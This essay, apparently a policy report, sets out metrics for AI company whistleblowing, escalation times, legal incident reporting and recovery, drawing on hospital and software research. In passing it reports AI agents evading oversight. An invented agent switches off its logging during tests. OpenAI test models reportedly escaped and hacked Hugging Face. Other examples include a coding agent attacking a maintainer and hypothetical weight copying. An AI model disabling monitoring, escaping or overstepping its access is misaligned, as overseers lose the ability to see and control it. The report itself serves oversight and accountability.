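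Anthropic's whistleblowing policy covers suspected breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes Anthropic as the first leading AI company to commit publicly to monitoring its own whistleblowing system. It adds that Anthropic had earlier shared some usage information informally during a review with METR. Anthropic also takes anonymous reports through NAVEX, whose main product displays a customer's figures next to the benchmark, so Anthropic may already be able to see how it compares.

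Anthropic does publish counts on other subjects. It sent 15,079 reports about its users to the US clearing house for missing and exploited children between January and June 2026, and it breaks that total down by how it detected the material. Its August 2026 risk report describes individual failures in the company's own conduct, including one in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. These descriptions help outsiders understand causes, but they don't show what share of staff concerns led to a change.

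Companies in other industries are more open. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases, mostly in their annual reports. The Future of Life Institute notes that Microsoft publishes annual figures. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes the number of allegations it receives about each reactor site, and NASA publishes individual aviation safety reports after removing details that could identify people. Both are national bodies that serve many employers, so no single company decides what to release.

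None of these is a ready-made target for an AI developer. At NAVEX's median rate, a company with 2,000 staff would receive 33 reports a year, but the middle 80% of organisations range from 0.3 to 13.6 reports per 100 staff, which would be 6 to 272 reports for a company that size. NAVEX also excludes organisations with fewer than ten reports a year, so a company with 300 staff appears in the data only if its rate is at least 3.3 per 100. The benchmark therefore overstates reporting rates at small companies. Nearly half the reports concern workplace conduct such as harassment, and only about 7% concern the environment, health and safety. A developer should therefore publish one rate for all reports, which it can compare with the benchmark, and another for concerns about its models.

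### Publishing figures when reports are few

Perhaps a handful of those 33 reports would concern a dangerous model. If the company announced that it had upheld one report about its coding agent in the spring, colleagues could probably guess who had made it. Readers can also subtract one total from another, as they can with survey results. If a company publishes a count of four reports for January to March and five for January to June, readers can tell that exactly one person reported something between April and June.

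A company can publish useful figures without exposing anyone by combining three years of reports, giving a range such as "fewer than ten", or withholding percentages until it has at least ten cases. It can also state that it acknowledged every report within two working days, which reveals nothing about their contents. An outside auditor with access to the complete files can confirm that statement and check each retaliation case.

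Developers could also send their figures to an independent body that publishes only the combined result. If six companies together received 48 reports about model safety and upheld 18, the body could publish that 38% were upheld without identifying any company. The group needs several companies of similar size, because with only two, each could subtract its own figures from the total and learn the other's.

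These limits apply only to publication. The board still needs the full figures, which California's law already requires large developers to give their directors every quarter. Confidentiality is also no reason to hide a count of zero. A company should publish the zero next to the audit result, because if auditors found 40 violations and staff reported none, either staff aren't reporting what they see or nobody is reading the logs.

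## Measuring time-to-escalation

Case records show how many concerns staff raise, but not how long each one took to reach someone who could act on it. This delay matters because a warning about a launch is of little use if it arrives after the launch. To measure the delay, a company has to define when it starts and ends, record both times reliably, and include the concerns that never reached anyone who could act on them.

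### Seven points on the timeline

An incident can pass through seven points worth timestamping: the problem begins, a system records the first signal, a person recognises it, someone raises a concern, a person with authority learns of it, that person decides what to do, and the company notifies an outside authority. Delays in the intervals between these points have different causes.

| Interval | From | To | Data source | What a long delay suggests |
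|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure time | Problem begins | First signal recorded | Version history, repeated tests | Tests or monitors miss the problem |
| Recognition time | First signal recorded | First person recognises it | Alert logs, access records, interviews | Unread logs, too many alerts, unclear alerts |
| Speaking-up time | First person recognises it | Concern raised | Messages, tickets, interviews | Fear, doubt, not knowing whom to tell |
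| Relay time | Concern raised | Person with authority informed | Tickets, messages, call records | Unclear authority, managers who hold concerns back |
| Decision time | Person with authority informed | Decision made | Meeting notes, release approvals | Missing evidence, vague rules, commercial pressure |
| Notification time | Decision made | Outside authority notified | Submission receipts, legal files | Slow legal review, doubt about whether the law applies |

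Time-to-escalation usually means speaking-up time plus relay time. In the invented case, the engineer went straight to the release manager, so all 30 hours were speaking-up time. If the test program had recorded the first forbidden run on Saturday at 22:00, recognition would have taken 36 hours, and the total measured from that first signal would be 66 hours. That total would include a weekend when nobody read the logs as well as the engineer's 30 hours of hesitation.

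The points can coincide or occur in a different order. For example, a company may have to notify an authority before it has decided how to fix the problem, so notification time can be negative.

The medians for separate intervals don't necessarily add up to the median for the total time. Suppose that in three incidents, employees take 1, 1 and 10 hours to speak up, and relaying the concern takes another 10, 1 and 1 hours. Both medians are one hour, but the totals are 11, 2 and 11 hours, with a median of 11. A company that publishes only the interval medians could appear to escalate concerns in two hours.

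Hospital researchers divide the process similarly. Difonzo (2019), in *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, reviewed 31 studies of how ward staff monitor patients, recognise that they are getting worse and call for help. One obstacle arose at the monitoring stage, when staff did not record patients' vital signs. An AI company that doesn't log what its agents do has the same gap and cannot calculate recognition time.

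### Alerts from automated monitors

An automated alert marks when a system recorded a signal. Recognition comes later, when a person reads the alert and understands that something may be wrong. The first message or action that refers to the alert's content is better evidence of recognition than pressing "acknowledge" on a phone, which doesn't prove that the person has read or understood the alert.

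Some monitors send alerts directly to a person with authority, which removes the speaking-up and relay stages. But a release manager who receives 300 alerts a day may not open the important one until the next morning, so the clock should stop when she reads it.

A monitor can also stop an agent automatically. The company made that decision in advance, when it wrote the rule, so the escalation time is close to zero. These automatic stops should be counted separately. If a company has 90 of them in a year, and staff escalate five of ten other incidents within 24 hours, the share escalated within 24 hours is 95% overall but only 50% for the incidents that depended on people.

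Changing a monitor's settings can also change the measured time-to-escalation. If a company makes a monitor less sensitive, the first alert comes later, and the time from alert to escalation falls even though nobody reacts faster. The company can check for this by running old logs through both versions of the monitor and comparing when each raises the first alert.

### Uncertain and missing times

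Companies often cannot date the start of a problem exactly. For example, an agent may have learned to switch off its logging at any point between two versions of the model. The company can then give a range for the start, from the last test the agent passed to the first recorded violation. A single date would make the measured time-to-escalation look more precise than it is.

Recognition is even harder to date after a serious incident, when everyone knows what happened. Investigators may find a message from three weeks earlier in which an engineer wrote that the agent was "acting weird". Staff may write ten such messages every week about harmless faults, but this one now looks like a warning. One remedy is to mix it with similar messages that led to nothing and give them all to reviewers who don't know the outcome. The reviewers mark the ones that the company's rules at the time required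 someone to escalate. If they don't mark this one, time-to-escalation should probably be measured from a later point.

Much of the early discussion leaves no record, since an engineer may first mention the problem at lunch and the manager may answer in a phone call. Within a few days, investigators can ask each person separately when these conversations happened and record any difference between their estimates as a range. Recording every conversation would give more exact times, but it would also discourage the informal talk in which people raise concerns they are unsure about. A short note in the incident log afterwards, with the approximate time and the names, is enough.

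Disputes about severity can remove slow cases from the figures. Suppose an engineer rates an incident as severe and a manager lowers the rating four days later. If the company measures only incidents with a final rating of severe, the figures leave out this incident and its four-day delay. The company should include every incident that anyone with relevant knowledge initially rated as severe, and show both the initial and final ratings.

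Incomplete records create a similar problem in research. In *Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team*, Barbosa, Gomes and colleagues (2016) started with 478 emergency team calls at a Portuguese hospital and kept 285 after excluding incomplete records and patients who had been in hospital for less than six hours. In 22.1% of the remaining calls, staff had failed to activate the team properly. The share could differ among the excluded calls, because a hurried or confused response may also produce a poor record.

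### Cases that nobody escalated

Warnings that never reached anyone with authority are the most serious gap, because they have no escalation time to average. For example, staff at an AI company might escalate eight of ten incidents after 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 and 30 hours, and still not have escalated the other two after 72 hours, when the company compiles its figures.

Seven of the ten cases, or 70%, reached a person with authority within 24 hours. If the analyst drops the two silent cases because their times are blank, the share rises to seven of eight, or 87.5%. Dropping them also lowers the average time to 7.9 hours. If those two had reached someone at hour 72, the average for all ten would be 20.7 hours, and the true average must be higher than that.

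Survival analysis is a set of statistical methods for cases like these. Medical researchers developed much of it to study how long patients live after treatment. Some patients are still alive when a study ends, so researchers know only that they survived at least that long. Statisticians call such observations censored. An incident still unescalated after 72 hours is also censored, because we know only that its time-to-escalation is longer than that.

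The commonest method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, calculates the share of cases still waiting after a given time:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

The formula multiplies one factor for each time up to t at which staff escalated a case. In each factor, d is the number of cases escalated at that time and n is the number still waiting just before it. In the example, one of ten cases reaches a manager at hour 1, which leaves 9/10. Two of the remaining nine reach a manager at hour 2, which leaves 9/10 × 7/9 = 0.7. After the escalations at hours 3, 5, 8 and 12, S is 0.3. The estimated share escalated within 24 hours is therefore 70%, the same as the simple count.

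The method becomes more useful when the company has followed some cases for less time than others. Suppose someone recognised one of the two silent problems only 10 hours before the company compiled its figures, so nobody yet knows whether it will reach a manager within 24 hours. Treating it as a failure puts the share escalated within 24 hours at 70%, and dropping it puts the share at 78% (seven of nine). The Kaplan–Meier estimate counts it among the waiting cases for its first 10 hours and then removes it. That leaves three cases waiting just before hour 12. When one of them is escalated at hour 12, S falls from 0.4 to 0.4 × 2/3 = 0.27, so the estimated share is 73%.

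This estimate assumes that the case that dropped out was as likely to reach a manager later as those that remained. The assumption fails if engineers fix a problem themselves and close the case, because nobody will then escalate it. The analyst should count "closed without escalation" as a separate outcome, not as an unfinished case. Other versions of the method can handle start times that the company knows only within a range.

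A graph of S over time is also harder to manipulate than a percentage at one cut-off. In the original example, the share escalated is 40% after 4 hours, 70% after 24 and 80% after 48, so a company could choose the cut-off that makes it look best. With only ten incidents, the 95% confidence interval around the 70% runs from about 35% to 93%, so a rise to 80% next quarter would be little evidence of improvement.

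Analysts can use the log-rank test to check whether two groups' curves differ by more than chance would explain. Bachmann, Michimura and colleagues (2025), in *The critical role of timely medical emergency team activation*, used it at a Swiss hospital to compare how soon staff called the emergency team for cancer patients and for other patients, and found no significant difference. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Prognostic factors associated with survival distribution*, also applied survival methods to delayed emergency calls. An AI company could use the test to compare night shifts with day shifts, but would need far more than ten incidents.

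Survival analysis still leaves out problems that nobody has noticed or mentioned. If a random audit of agent logs finds any, the company should add them to the data, along with the time someone first opened the relevant log, according to access records.

### Testing escalation rules on ten AI incidents

Time-to-escalation also covers only events that qualify for escalation under the company's rules or the law. If the rules don't cover a dangerous event, staff can follow them perfectly and still tell nobody. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem by applying a set of criteria to ten AI incidents. The criteria concern when governments should coordinate internationally, a much higher threshold than telling a release manager, but the weaknesses the paper found can also affect a company's internal rules.

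They derived eight criteria from AI regulation and from practice in health, finance, cybersecurity, aviation and nuclear safety:

| Criterion | What assessors ask |
|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Did AI contribute to the incident? |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude this field, such as military use? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did model weights leave the developer's control, or did the developer lose control of a model? |
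| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones in a set period? |
| 5. Harm | Has recognised harm occurred, and is it severe or catastrophic (level 4 or 5 of 5)? |
| 6. Cross-border spread | Does containing it require international coordination? |
| 7. Irreversible harm | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a weakness that others share? |

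Assessors go through the criteria in order and reach one of three results. "Escalate" means the incident needs an international response, "alert" means other countries should receive information or support, and "discard" means neither is necessary. An incident that meets criterion 3 goes straight to escalation, even if nobody has confirmed harm.

Five of the ten incidents ended in escalation. They were a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool, the mass production of sexualised deepfakes with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm among chatbot users, and two Russian operations, one to spread false news and one to plant propaganda in AI training data. Two others led to alerts. In one, security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database on a platform for AI agents. In the other, a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer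 who had rejected its work.

The three discarded cases were an alleged ricin plot in which the role of AI was unconfirmed, the reported use of AI to select military targets, and an alleged failure to escalate at OpenAI. The company's systems had reportedly flagged a user's violent conversations, but it allegedly didn't alert the authorities, and the user later carried out a school shooting. The criteria exclude this case because AI could have helped detect the danger but did not cause it. It may still be the most important of the ten cases for measuring time-to-escalation, because it suggests that a company needs to record warnings about dangerous people as well as dangerous models.

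Gomez and colleagues found four features of current rules that make them miss incidents:

- **Waiting for confirmed harm.** SB 53 does this with stolen weights, although the developer can see the theft but usually not what the thief does next. International health rules avoid this by requiring countries to report any case of smallpox, however few people are ill.
- **Judging each event alone.** At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Each might rate only 2 or 3 for severity, although together they did severe damage. EU rules for financial companies require them to combine computer incidents that have the same root cause.
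- **Thresholds that staff can't apply.** The EU's AI Act includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, which an engineer can't read off a log. SB 53 has clear numbers for catastrophic risk, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but they exclude many serious incidents.
- **Looking for a single event.** OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. This harm has no clear beginning, so a rule that waits for an incident never applies.

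The researchers propose handling continuous harm by setting a tolerance in advance and escalating when the rate exceeds it, as banks do with fraud losses. This also provides a start time for measuring time-to-escalation. If a company tolerates signs of crisis in 0.07% of users and the rate reaches 0.10% on a Tuesday, the first signal dates from that Tuesday. But developers currently set their own tolerances, so they decide how much harm counts as normal.

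In a separate summary, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado recommend mapping who can observe each stage of an incident and, before an incident happens, defining measurable substitutes for legal terms. For an AI company, that might mean telling engineers to escalate any unexplained copying of weights and leaving lawyers to decide later whether it meets a legal definition.

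The team tested its own criteria on ten incidents it had chosen, without independent assessors. The test included few routine events, so it can't measure how many false alarms the criteria would produce. Another team using the same severity scale might also classify some incidents differently. Neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any single category, and the scale has no rule for combining categories, but the paper reports that both passed the severity threshold once the team assessed them as groups.

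### What starts the legal clock

Laws set deadlines for the last interval on the timeline, but their clocks start at different points.

| Rules | Recipient | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The company becomes aware that its model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | The company discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days |
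| New York's RAISE Act | Office within the Department of Financial Services | The company determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it | 72 hours |

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European Commission's Safety & Security Chapter turns this into specific deadlines for companies that sign the code. They have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights, and ten for a death. They have 15 days to report serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights. The same deadlines apply when a company only thinks it reasonably likely that its model led to the harm.

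Both American laws also give a company 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, once it discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The New York rules take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026).

The deadline for reporting an incident can vary by more than two weeks, depending on the state and on what counts as "discovering" the incident or "reasonably believing" that it happened. Suppose a reportable incident happens on 1 March 2027. An engineer reads the log on 7 March, and the company's lawyers conclude on 11 March that the incident meets the legal definition. In New York, the report is due on 10 March if the log gave reasonable grounds for belief, and otherwise on 14 March. In California, it is due on 22 March if the engineer's reading counts as discovery, or 26 March if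 only the lawyers' conclusion does.

A bill analysis from the California State Assembly wrongly gives the deadline as 15 days from the incident, which would be 16 March in this example. Under the statutory text, as reproduced by the legal publisher Counsel Stack, the 15 days run from discovery. New York's wording doesn't specify which of its two starting points applies when they differ. The earlier one is the safer choice, because otherwise a company could postpone its deadline by postponing its decision.

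The definitions matter more than the deadlines, because the deadlines apply only to incidents that meet the definitions. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) counts theft of weights and loss of control only if they lead to death or bodily injury. It also counts harm from a catastrophic risk. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring is the only trigger that requires no harm, but the deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. The agent in the invented case switched off its logging during a test, so the company would probably have had nothing to report.

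A July 2026 incident exposed this gap in California. OpenAI models under internal testing escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI disclosed it anyway. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company then asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. The rules may soon change, because California's governor ordered state agencies in September to develop AI safety regulations, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026).

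Legal reports won't give outsiders a time-to-escalation figure either, because California and New York don't ask when an employee first recognised the problem. They ask for the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. Outsiders also may not know about every incident. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. Without the full list, nobody outside the company can calculate what share reached management in time.

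### What hospitals have learned about delayed calls

Hospitals have the best evidence on whether slow escalation is dangerous. Many have an emergency team of intensive care staff that ward nurses and doctors can call when a patient's vital signs cross a set limit. The patient's record shows when the signs became abnormal, and the team's records show when the call came.

*Delayed emergency team calls and associated hospital mortality* (Chen, Bellomo and colleagues, 2015) analysed 3,135 emergency calls from a 2004 trial in 23 hospitals. Almost a third were late, meaning they came more than 15 minutes after staff had documented that the patient was unstable. After adjustment for other differences between patients, late calls were associated with higher odds of death (odds ratio 1.79, 95% confidence interval 1.43 to 2.27). If 10% of patients with prompt calls died, this would mean that about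 17% of patients with late calls died.

Bachmann and colleagues studied 3,214 patients at Bern University Hospital for whom staff called the team between 2012 and 2019. Each hour between the first abnormal reading and the call was associated with 3% higher odds of death within 30 days, which compounds to about 43% over 12 hours. The researchers looked back only 24 hours before each call, so they would have missed the start of longer delays.

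*The Impact of Delayed Rapid Response System Activation* (2025), a textbook chapter, concludes that emergency teams save lives. The figures fit that conclusion and several others. Chen and colleagues found that late calls were more common at night and for patients over 75. A hospital at night may have fewer staff both to call the team and to treat the patient, and older patients are more likely to die however quickly help arrives. Statistical adjustment can remove such differences only if researchers have measured them well. Bachmann and colleagues had a standard measure of how ill patients were only for those who went to intensive care.

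Both studies also included only patients for whom someone eventually called the team, and this alone can make delay appear to increase deaths. Suppose there are 100 patients with abnormal signs. Fifty are robust and will all survive, and 50 are frail and have a 40% risk of death, regardless of when the team is called. Nurses call the team at once for half of each group, and 10 of these 50 patients die (20%). They wait ten hours for the other half, during which 20 of the 25 robust patients recover and no longer need a call. That leaves late calls for 5 robust and 25 frail patients, and 10 of these 30 die (33%). The odds ratio for death is 2, higher than the one Chen and colleagues found, even though the delay caused no deaths.

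Randomised trials avoid much of this problem because chance decides which hospitals or patients get the faster system. The trial in 23 hospitals did not show that introducing emergency teams improved outcomes overall. But staff never called the team for most of the patients who later had a cardiac arrest, according to a summary of Chen, Bellomo and Flabouris (2009), *The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events*. The new teams also reduced late calls only modestly, to about 29% of calls, compared with about 35% in the other hospitals. The trial is therefore a weak test of whether faster escalation saves lives.

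Automated alerts are a more direct attempt to speed up escalation. *Effects of Real-Time Automated Clinical Deterioration Alert and Trigger Systems* (Chua, Azimirad and Chia, 2025) reviewed 18 studies of systems that notify someone other than the patient's own nurse. Two before-and-after studies found 40% fewer cardiac arrests. Deaths fell by 20% in the combined results, but the confidence interval ran from a 38% fall to a 5% rise, and every study had at least a moderate risk of bias.

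*Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* reviews studies of alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The non-randomised studies together found 31% fewer deaths with alerts. The randomised trials found 15% fewer, with a confidence interval from 39% fewer to 17% more. The benefit may be real, but the non-randomised studies probably exaggerate it.

An AI company therefore can't claim that cutting its median from ten hours to five will prevent a particular number of incidents. It can defend the goal on the simpler ground that a concern escalated on Friday comes too late to stop Thursday's launch. Whether an escalation is fast enough depends on how long the company has before the damage becomes irreversible. Thirty hours was fast enough for the engineer in the invented case, but if an agent were copying the model's weights to an outside server, 30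 minutes could be too slow.

### False alarms

Staff can escalate faster if they wait for less evidence, but more of their warnings will be wrong. Suppose monitors and staff at an AI company notice 1,000 unusual results a month, ten of which are dangerous. Under a strict rule, staff escalate 27 results, seven of them dangerous. Under a looser rule, they escalate 199, nine of them dangerous.

If the release manager needs half an hour for each case, her monthly workload rises from 13.5 hours to 99.5. The company spends 43 extra hours for each of the two additional dangers it catches, which is worthwhile if the danger is a stolen model but excessive if it is a minor fault. The extra work can also cancel out the gain in speed. With 199 cases to review, the manager may reach the urgent one a day later, so decision time rises as time-to-escalation falls. The company should therefore report both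 intervals, along with the share of escalations that led to action.

It is hard to tell whether an emergency call was a false alarm from where the patient went next. At the Bern hospital, any worried member of staff can call the emergency team for any reason, and concern was the stated reason for about 30% of calls. Only 34% of these patients went to intensive or intermediate care, compared with 56% of patients whose calls had other reasons. The other concern calls were not necessarily wasted, since the team may have treated patients on the ward or ruled out something serious. According to Bachmann and colleagues, only about a third of all patients in the "concern" group had abnormal readings, so staff may have noticed signs that the numerical limits did not cover.

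A company can reduce the disruption from false alarms by having a reviewer on duty who checks every concern first. The reviewer needs the authority to pause a launch for a few hours, or the extra step only adds to relay time. Using a reviewer is safer than asking engineers to be more certain before they speak up. The engineer in the invented case suspected a fault in the test, and if she had needed to rule that out first, she might still have been checking when the agent was released on Thursday.

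## Measuring recovery from incidents

After a warning reaches someone who can act on it, the company still has to stop the harm, restore its service and repair the cause. Recovery time measures how long that takes. Two analysts can get very different figures for the same incident unless the company has decided in advance when timing starts, what state counts as acceptable and who declares that the company has reached it.

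### When the clock starts and stops

Recorded recovery time depends on when measurement starts and stops. Boise State University's *Average Time to Resolve Incident* runs from when IT staff log a fault until the customer confirms that it is resolved. Customers often don't reply until at least the next day, so waiting for confirmation can add a day to a ten-minute repair. The measure also excludes the time before a fault is logged, even if the fault did damage for a week.

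Suppose an update to a released coding agent makes it delete some customers' files:

| Point | What happens | When | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm begins | The company releases the update | Monday 08:00 | One hour before |
| Detection | A monitor raises an alert | Monday 09:00 | 0 |
| Containment | The company blocks the agent from deleting anything | Monday 11:00 | 2 hours |
| Restored service | The previous version is back in full use | Monday 17:00 | 8 hours |
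| Repaired cause | A retrained version without the fault goes live | Friday 17:00 | 4 days, 8 hours |
| Verified absence of recurrence | The retrained version has run for 30 days without deleting files | Five weeks later | 34 days, 8 hours |

The recovery time is two hours, eight hours, four days or five weeks, depending on which endpoint is used. A company that publishes only the two-hour figure has shown that it can limit damage quickly, but at that point customers still had a severely impaired agent and nobody knew the cause.

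The US standards agency NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) makes similar distinctions for cyberattacks. Containment stops an incident from spreading, eradication removes its elements, such as malware and the weaknesses that attackers used, and recovery returns systems to normal operation. NIST recommends that someone check that the restored systems work and then use criteria to declare the end of recovery. It also recommends fixing root causes before those systems go back into use. In the example, the company restored its service four days before it repaired the cause, which was safe only because the previous version didn't have the fault.

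Someone outside the team that caused an incident should confirm that the agent meets the recovery criteria, because that team usually wants the incident to be over. If the fault returns two days later, the company should reopen the incident and keep the original starting time, so that one failed repair isn't counted as two quick recoveries.

Faster recovery is also not always better. An earlier NIST guide, from 2016, warns that starting recovery before investigators understand an intruder's methods can alert the intruder, who may change tactics and keep a way back in. A four-hour recovery target gives managers a reason to start too soon.

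The rarer the fault, the longer a team needs to watch for a recurrence. The agent in the original invented case switched off its logging in four of 1,000 test runs. If retraining had changed nothing, a repeat of the test would have had about a 2% chance of showing no violations. If retraining had only cut the rate to one in 1,000, that chance would have been about 37%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 runs without a violation.

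### Four measures of recovery

| Measure | How to calculate it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery time | Time of reaching the acceptable state minus the starting time | Starting the clock when someone opens a ticket |
| Recovery rate | Incidents recovered within a set limit, divided by all incidents that began at least that long ago | Leaving out incidents that are still open |
| Recurrence rate | Recovered incidents followed by another with the same cause within, say, 90 days, divided by all recovered incidents with 90 days of follow-up | Defining "the same cause" too narrowly |
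| Corrective actions finished on time | Actions completed by their original deadline, divided by all actions due in the period | Moving the deadline |

The recurrence rate depends on what the company records as a cause. Courtney Nash, who led research on the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), a public collection of software incident reports, thinks complex failures have several contributing factors rather than one root cause. In InfoQ's *Analyzing Incident Data across Organizations*, she argues that a particular combination is unlikely to occur twice. If she is right, a recurrence rate that counts only incidents with exactly the same factors will be close to zero at almost any company.

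An AI company can avoid this by recording several contributing factors for each incident and counting a recurrence whenever one of them returns. Suppose an agent deletes files in March and another emails private data to a stranger in May, both because nobody had tested what the agents had permission to do. The company would count the missing permission test as a recurrence, even though the two incidents look different.

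Corrective actions are the changes a company decides to make after an incident. An incident management guide from Google recommends agreeing on targets for completing them, after which teams weigh the actions against work on new features. If 20 actions are due in a quarter and staff finish 16 on time, the on-time completion rate is 80%. Postponing the deadlines for the other four would raise the rate to 100% without anyone doing more work. A reminder email also counts as much as a redesigned permission system in this rate, so a board should ask which actions are late as well as how many.

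### Recovery measures in the software industry

DORA, a long-running research programme on how organisations deliver software, did much to popularise mean time to recover (MTTR). *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) explains that DORA replaced MTTR in 2023 with "failed deployment recovery time". The old definition did not distinguish failures caused by a software change from those with an external cause, such as a data centre outage. The new metric covers only failures that follow a change to software in use.

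Microsoft uses a broader measure called "Incident Mitigation Time", the time from detecting a problem in a live service to mitigating it. It is part of the company's system for measuring how well its engineering works, described in *EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026). The paper presents it as a measure of how much incidents disrupt developers, rather than of quality for customers.

For the agent that deleted files, Microsoft's measure would probably give two hours, because blocking deletions mitigated the problem. DORA's would give nine hours if measured from the update until service was restored. Neither measures the time until the cause was repaired. DORA's measure would also leave out incidents that don't follow a failed update, such as an outsider stealing a password or a user finding a way around a model's safeguards months after release. An AI company that uses DORA's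 measure needs another one for such incidents.

Houck and colleagues pair mitigation time with the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) that a team completes per incident. The ratio is meant to show whether teams are building faster without breaking more. But if AI agents start writing much of a team's code, and as a result it goes from 200 pull requests and 10 incidents to 400 pull requests and 15 incidents, the ratio improves from 20 to about 27 even though customers experience 50% more incidents.

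They also report that after an organisation of 3,000 Microsoft developers adopted an AI agent for handling incidents, its mitigation time improved 2.4 times faster than that of the company as a whole. They acknowledge that this was not a controlled experiment. The organisation may have had more room to improve, or made other changes at the same time.

### Including the depth of a disruption

A recovery time treats a slight slowdown and a complete outage alike if they last equally long. The 2016 NIST guide notes that recovery is often not a simple matter of on or off, since a service may run at reduced capacity for a while or even get worse before it gets better. Resilience loss, a measure from earthquake engineering, takes this into account:

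resilience loss = ∫ (100 − Q(t)) dt, from the start of the disruption to full recovery

Q(t) is performance at time t, as a percentage of normal. The formula adds up the shortfall from normal performance over the whole disruption, which equals the area between the performance curve and the 100% line.

If performance drops by 60 points and recovers in a straight line over ten hours, the area is a triangle, and the loss is ½ × 60 × 10 = 300 point-hours. A 30-point drop that recovers in a straight line over 20 hours also loses ½ × 30 × 20 = 300 point-hours, but the consequences may be very different. If a monitoring system needs 60% of its capacity to check the most dangerous agents, the deeper drop leaves some of them unchecked for three hours and 20 minutes. During the shallower drop, the system can still check them all because its capacity never falls below 70%.

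For AI safety, the choice of Q matters even more. Suppose a released agent breaks a safety rule in 0.4% of its runs, and the company takes it offline for six days (144 hours) to retrain it. If Q is the percentage of normal work that the agent completes properly, the shutdown counts as a loss of 100 × 144 = 14,400 point-hours. Leaving the faulty agent running for those six days would count as a loss of only 0.4 × 144, or about 58. A manager with a target for this figure would be rewarded for leaving a dangerous agent in use. The company should therefore calculate loss of service separately from loss of protection, and never set a target for loss of service that discourages a shutdown.

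### A few long incidents dominate the mean

Suppose a company recovers from five incidents in 1, 1, 2, 2 and 44 hours. The mean is 50/5 = 10 hours, which is far from all five recovery times. The median is 2 hours, and the company recovered from 80% of the incidents within four hours.

In the next quarter, the company's five recoveries take 2, 2, 4, 4 and 8 hours. The mean falls by 60% to 4 hours, an apparent improvement, although four of the five recoveries take twice as long as their counterparts in the previous quarter. The median doubles to 4 hours, and the four-hour recovery rate is still 80%. The company could accurately report that recovery had improved, worsened or stayed the same, depending on which measure it used.

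The median has its own weakness, because it would be 2 hours in the first quarter even if the longest incident had lasted a month. Customers feel the long incidents most. Brooker (2026), in *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, points out that a longer outage catches more people, so the average customer's experience is worse than the average outage. For someone who arrives at a random moment during an outage, the average remaining wait is:

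(mean of the squared durations) / (2 × mean duration)

For the first quarter, this is 389.2/(2 × 10), or about 19.5 hours, which is almost twice the mean and almost ten times the median. The 44-hour incident accounts for 88% of the outage time. Brooker therefore objects to trimmed averages, which discard the longest cases as outliers.

### Why a real improvement may not be visible

In the 2021 VOID data, companies resolved 53% of incidents within two hours, as far as outsiders could see, but a few lasted far longer. A few long incidents can therefore change a company's mean incident duration more than an improvement in how it responds.

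*Incident Metrics in SRE*, by the Google engineer Davidovič, used incident data from three companies to test whether mean incident duration reliably shows an improvement. He randomly divided each company's incidents into two groups, shortened every incident in one group by 10% and compared the means, repeating this many times. The shortened group still had the longer mean in 38% of the simulations for one company, 40% for another and 20% for the third, according to the results quoted in Blameless' *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?*. The third company had by far the most incidents, 609 in 2019 compared with 173 and 103 (Nash, 2022, *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics*).

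Davidovič also ran the simulation without shortening any incidents, and the means still often appeared to improve or worsen substantially. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024) drew 25 simulated incidents a month from an unchanging distribution with a mean of 15 minutes. The monthly average stayed below 5 minutes at first, jumped to about 12 in the third month, fell steadily until the eighth and rose sharply in the twelfth. Although these movements were random, a manager could easily have found a reason for each.

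VOID's researchers repeated Davidovič's experiment with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies. Although they had shortened the incidents, the average duration rose about a third of the time (Nash, 2022, *Rethinking Reliability*). They also found almost no relationship between an incident's duration and its severity. One company's average was high because of a 116-hour log update that nobody considered urgent. The data come from public reports, mostly on status pages, so the database may lack incidents that companies preferred not to publicise.

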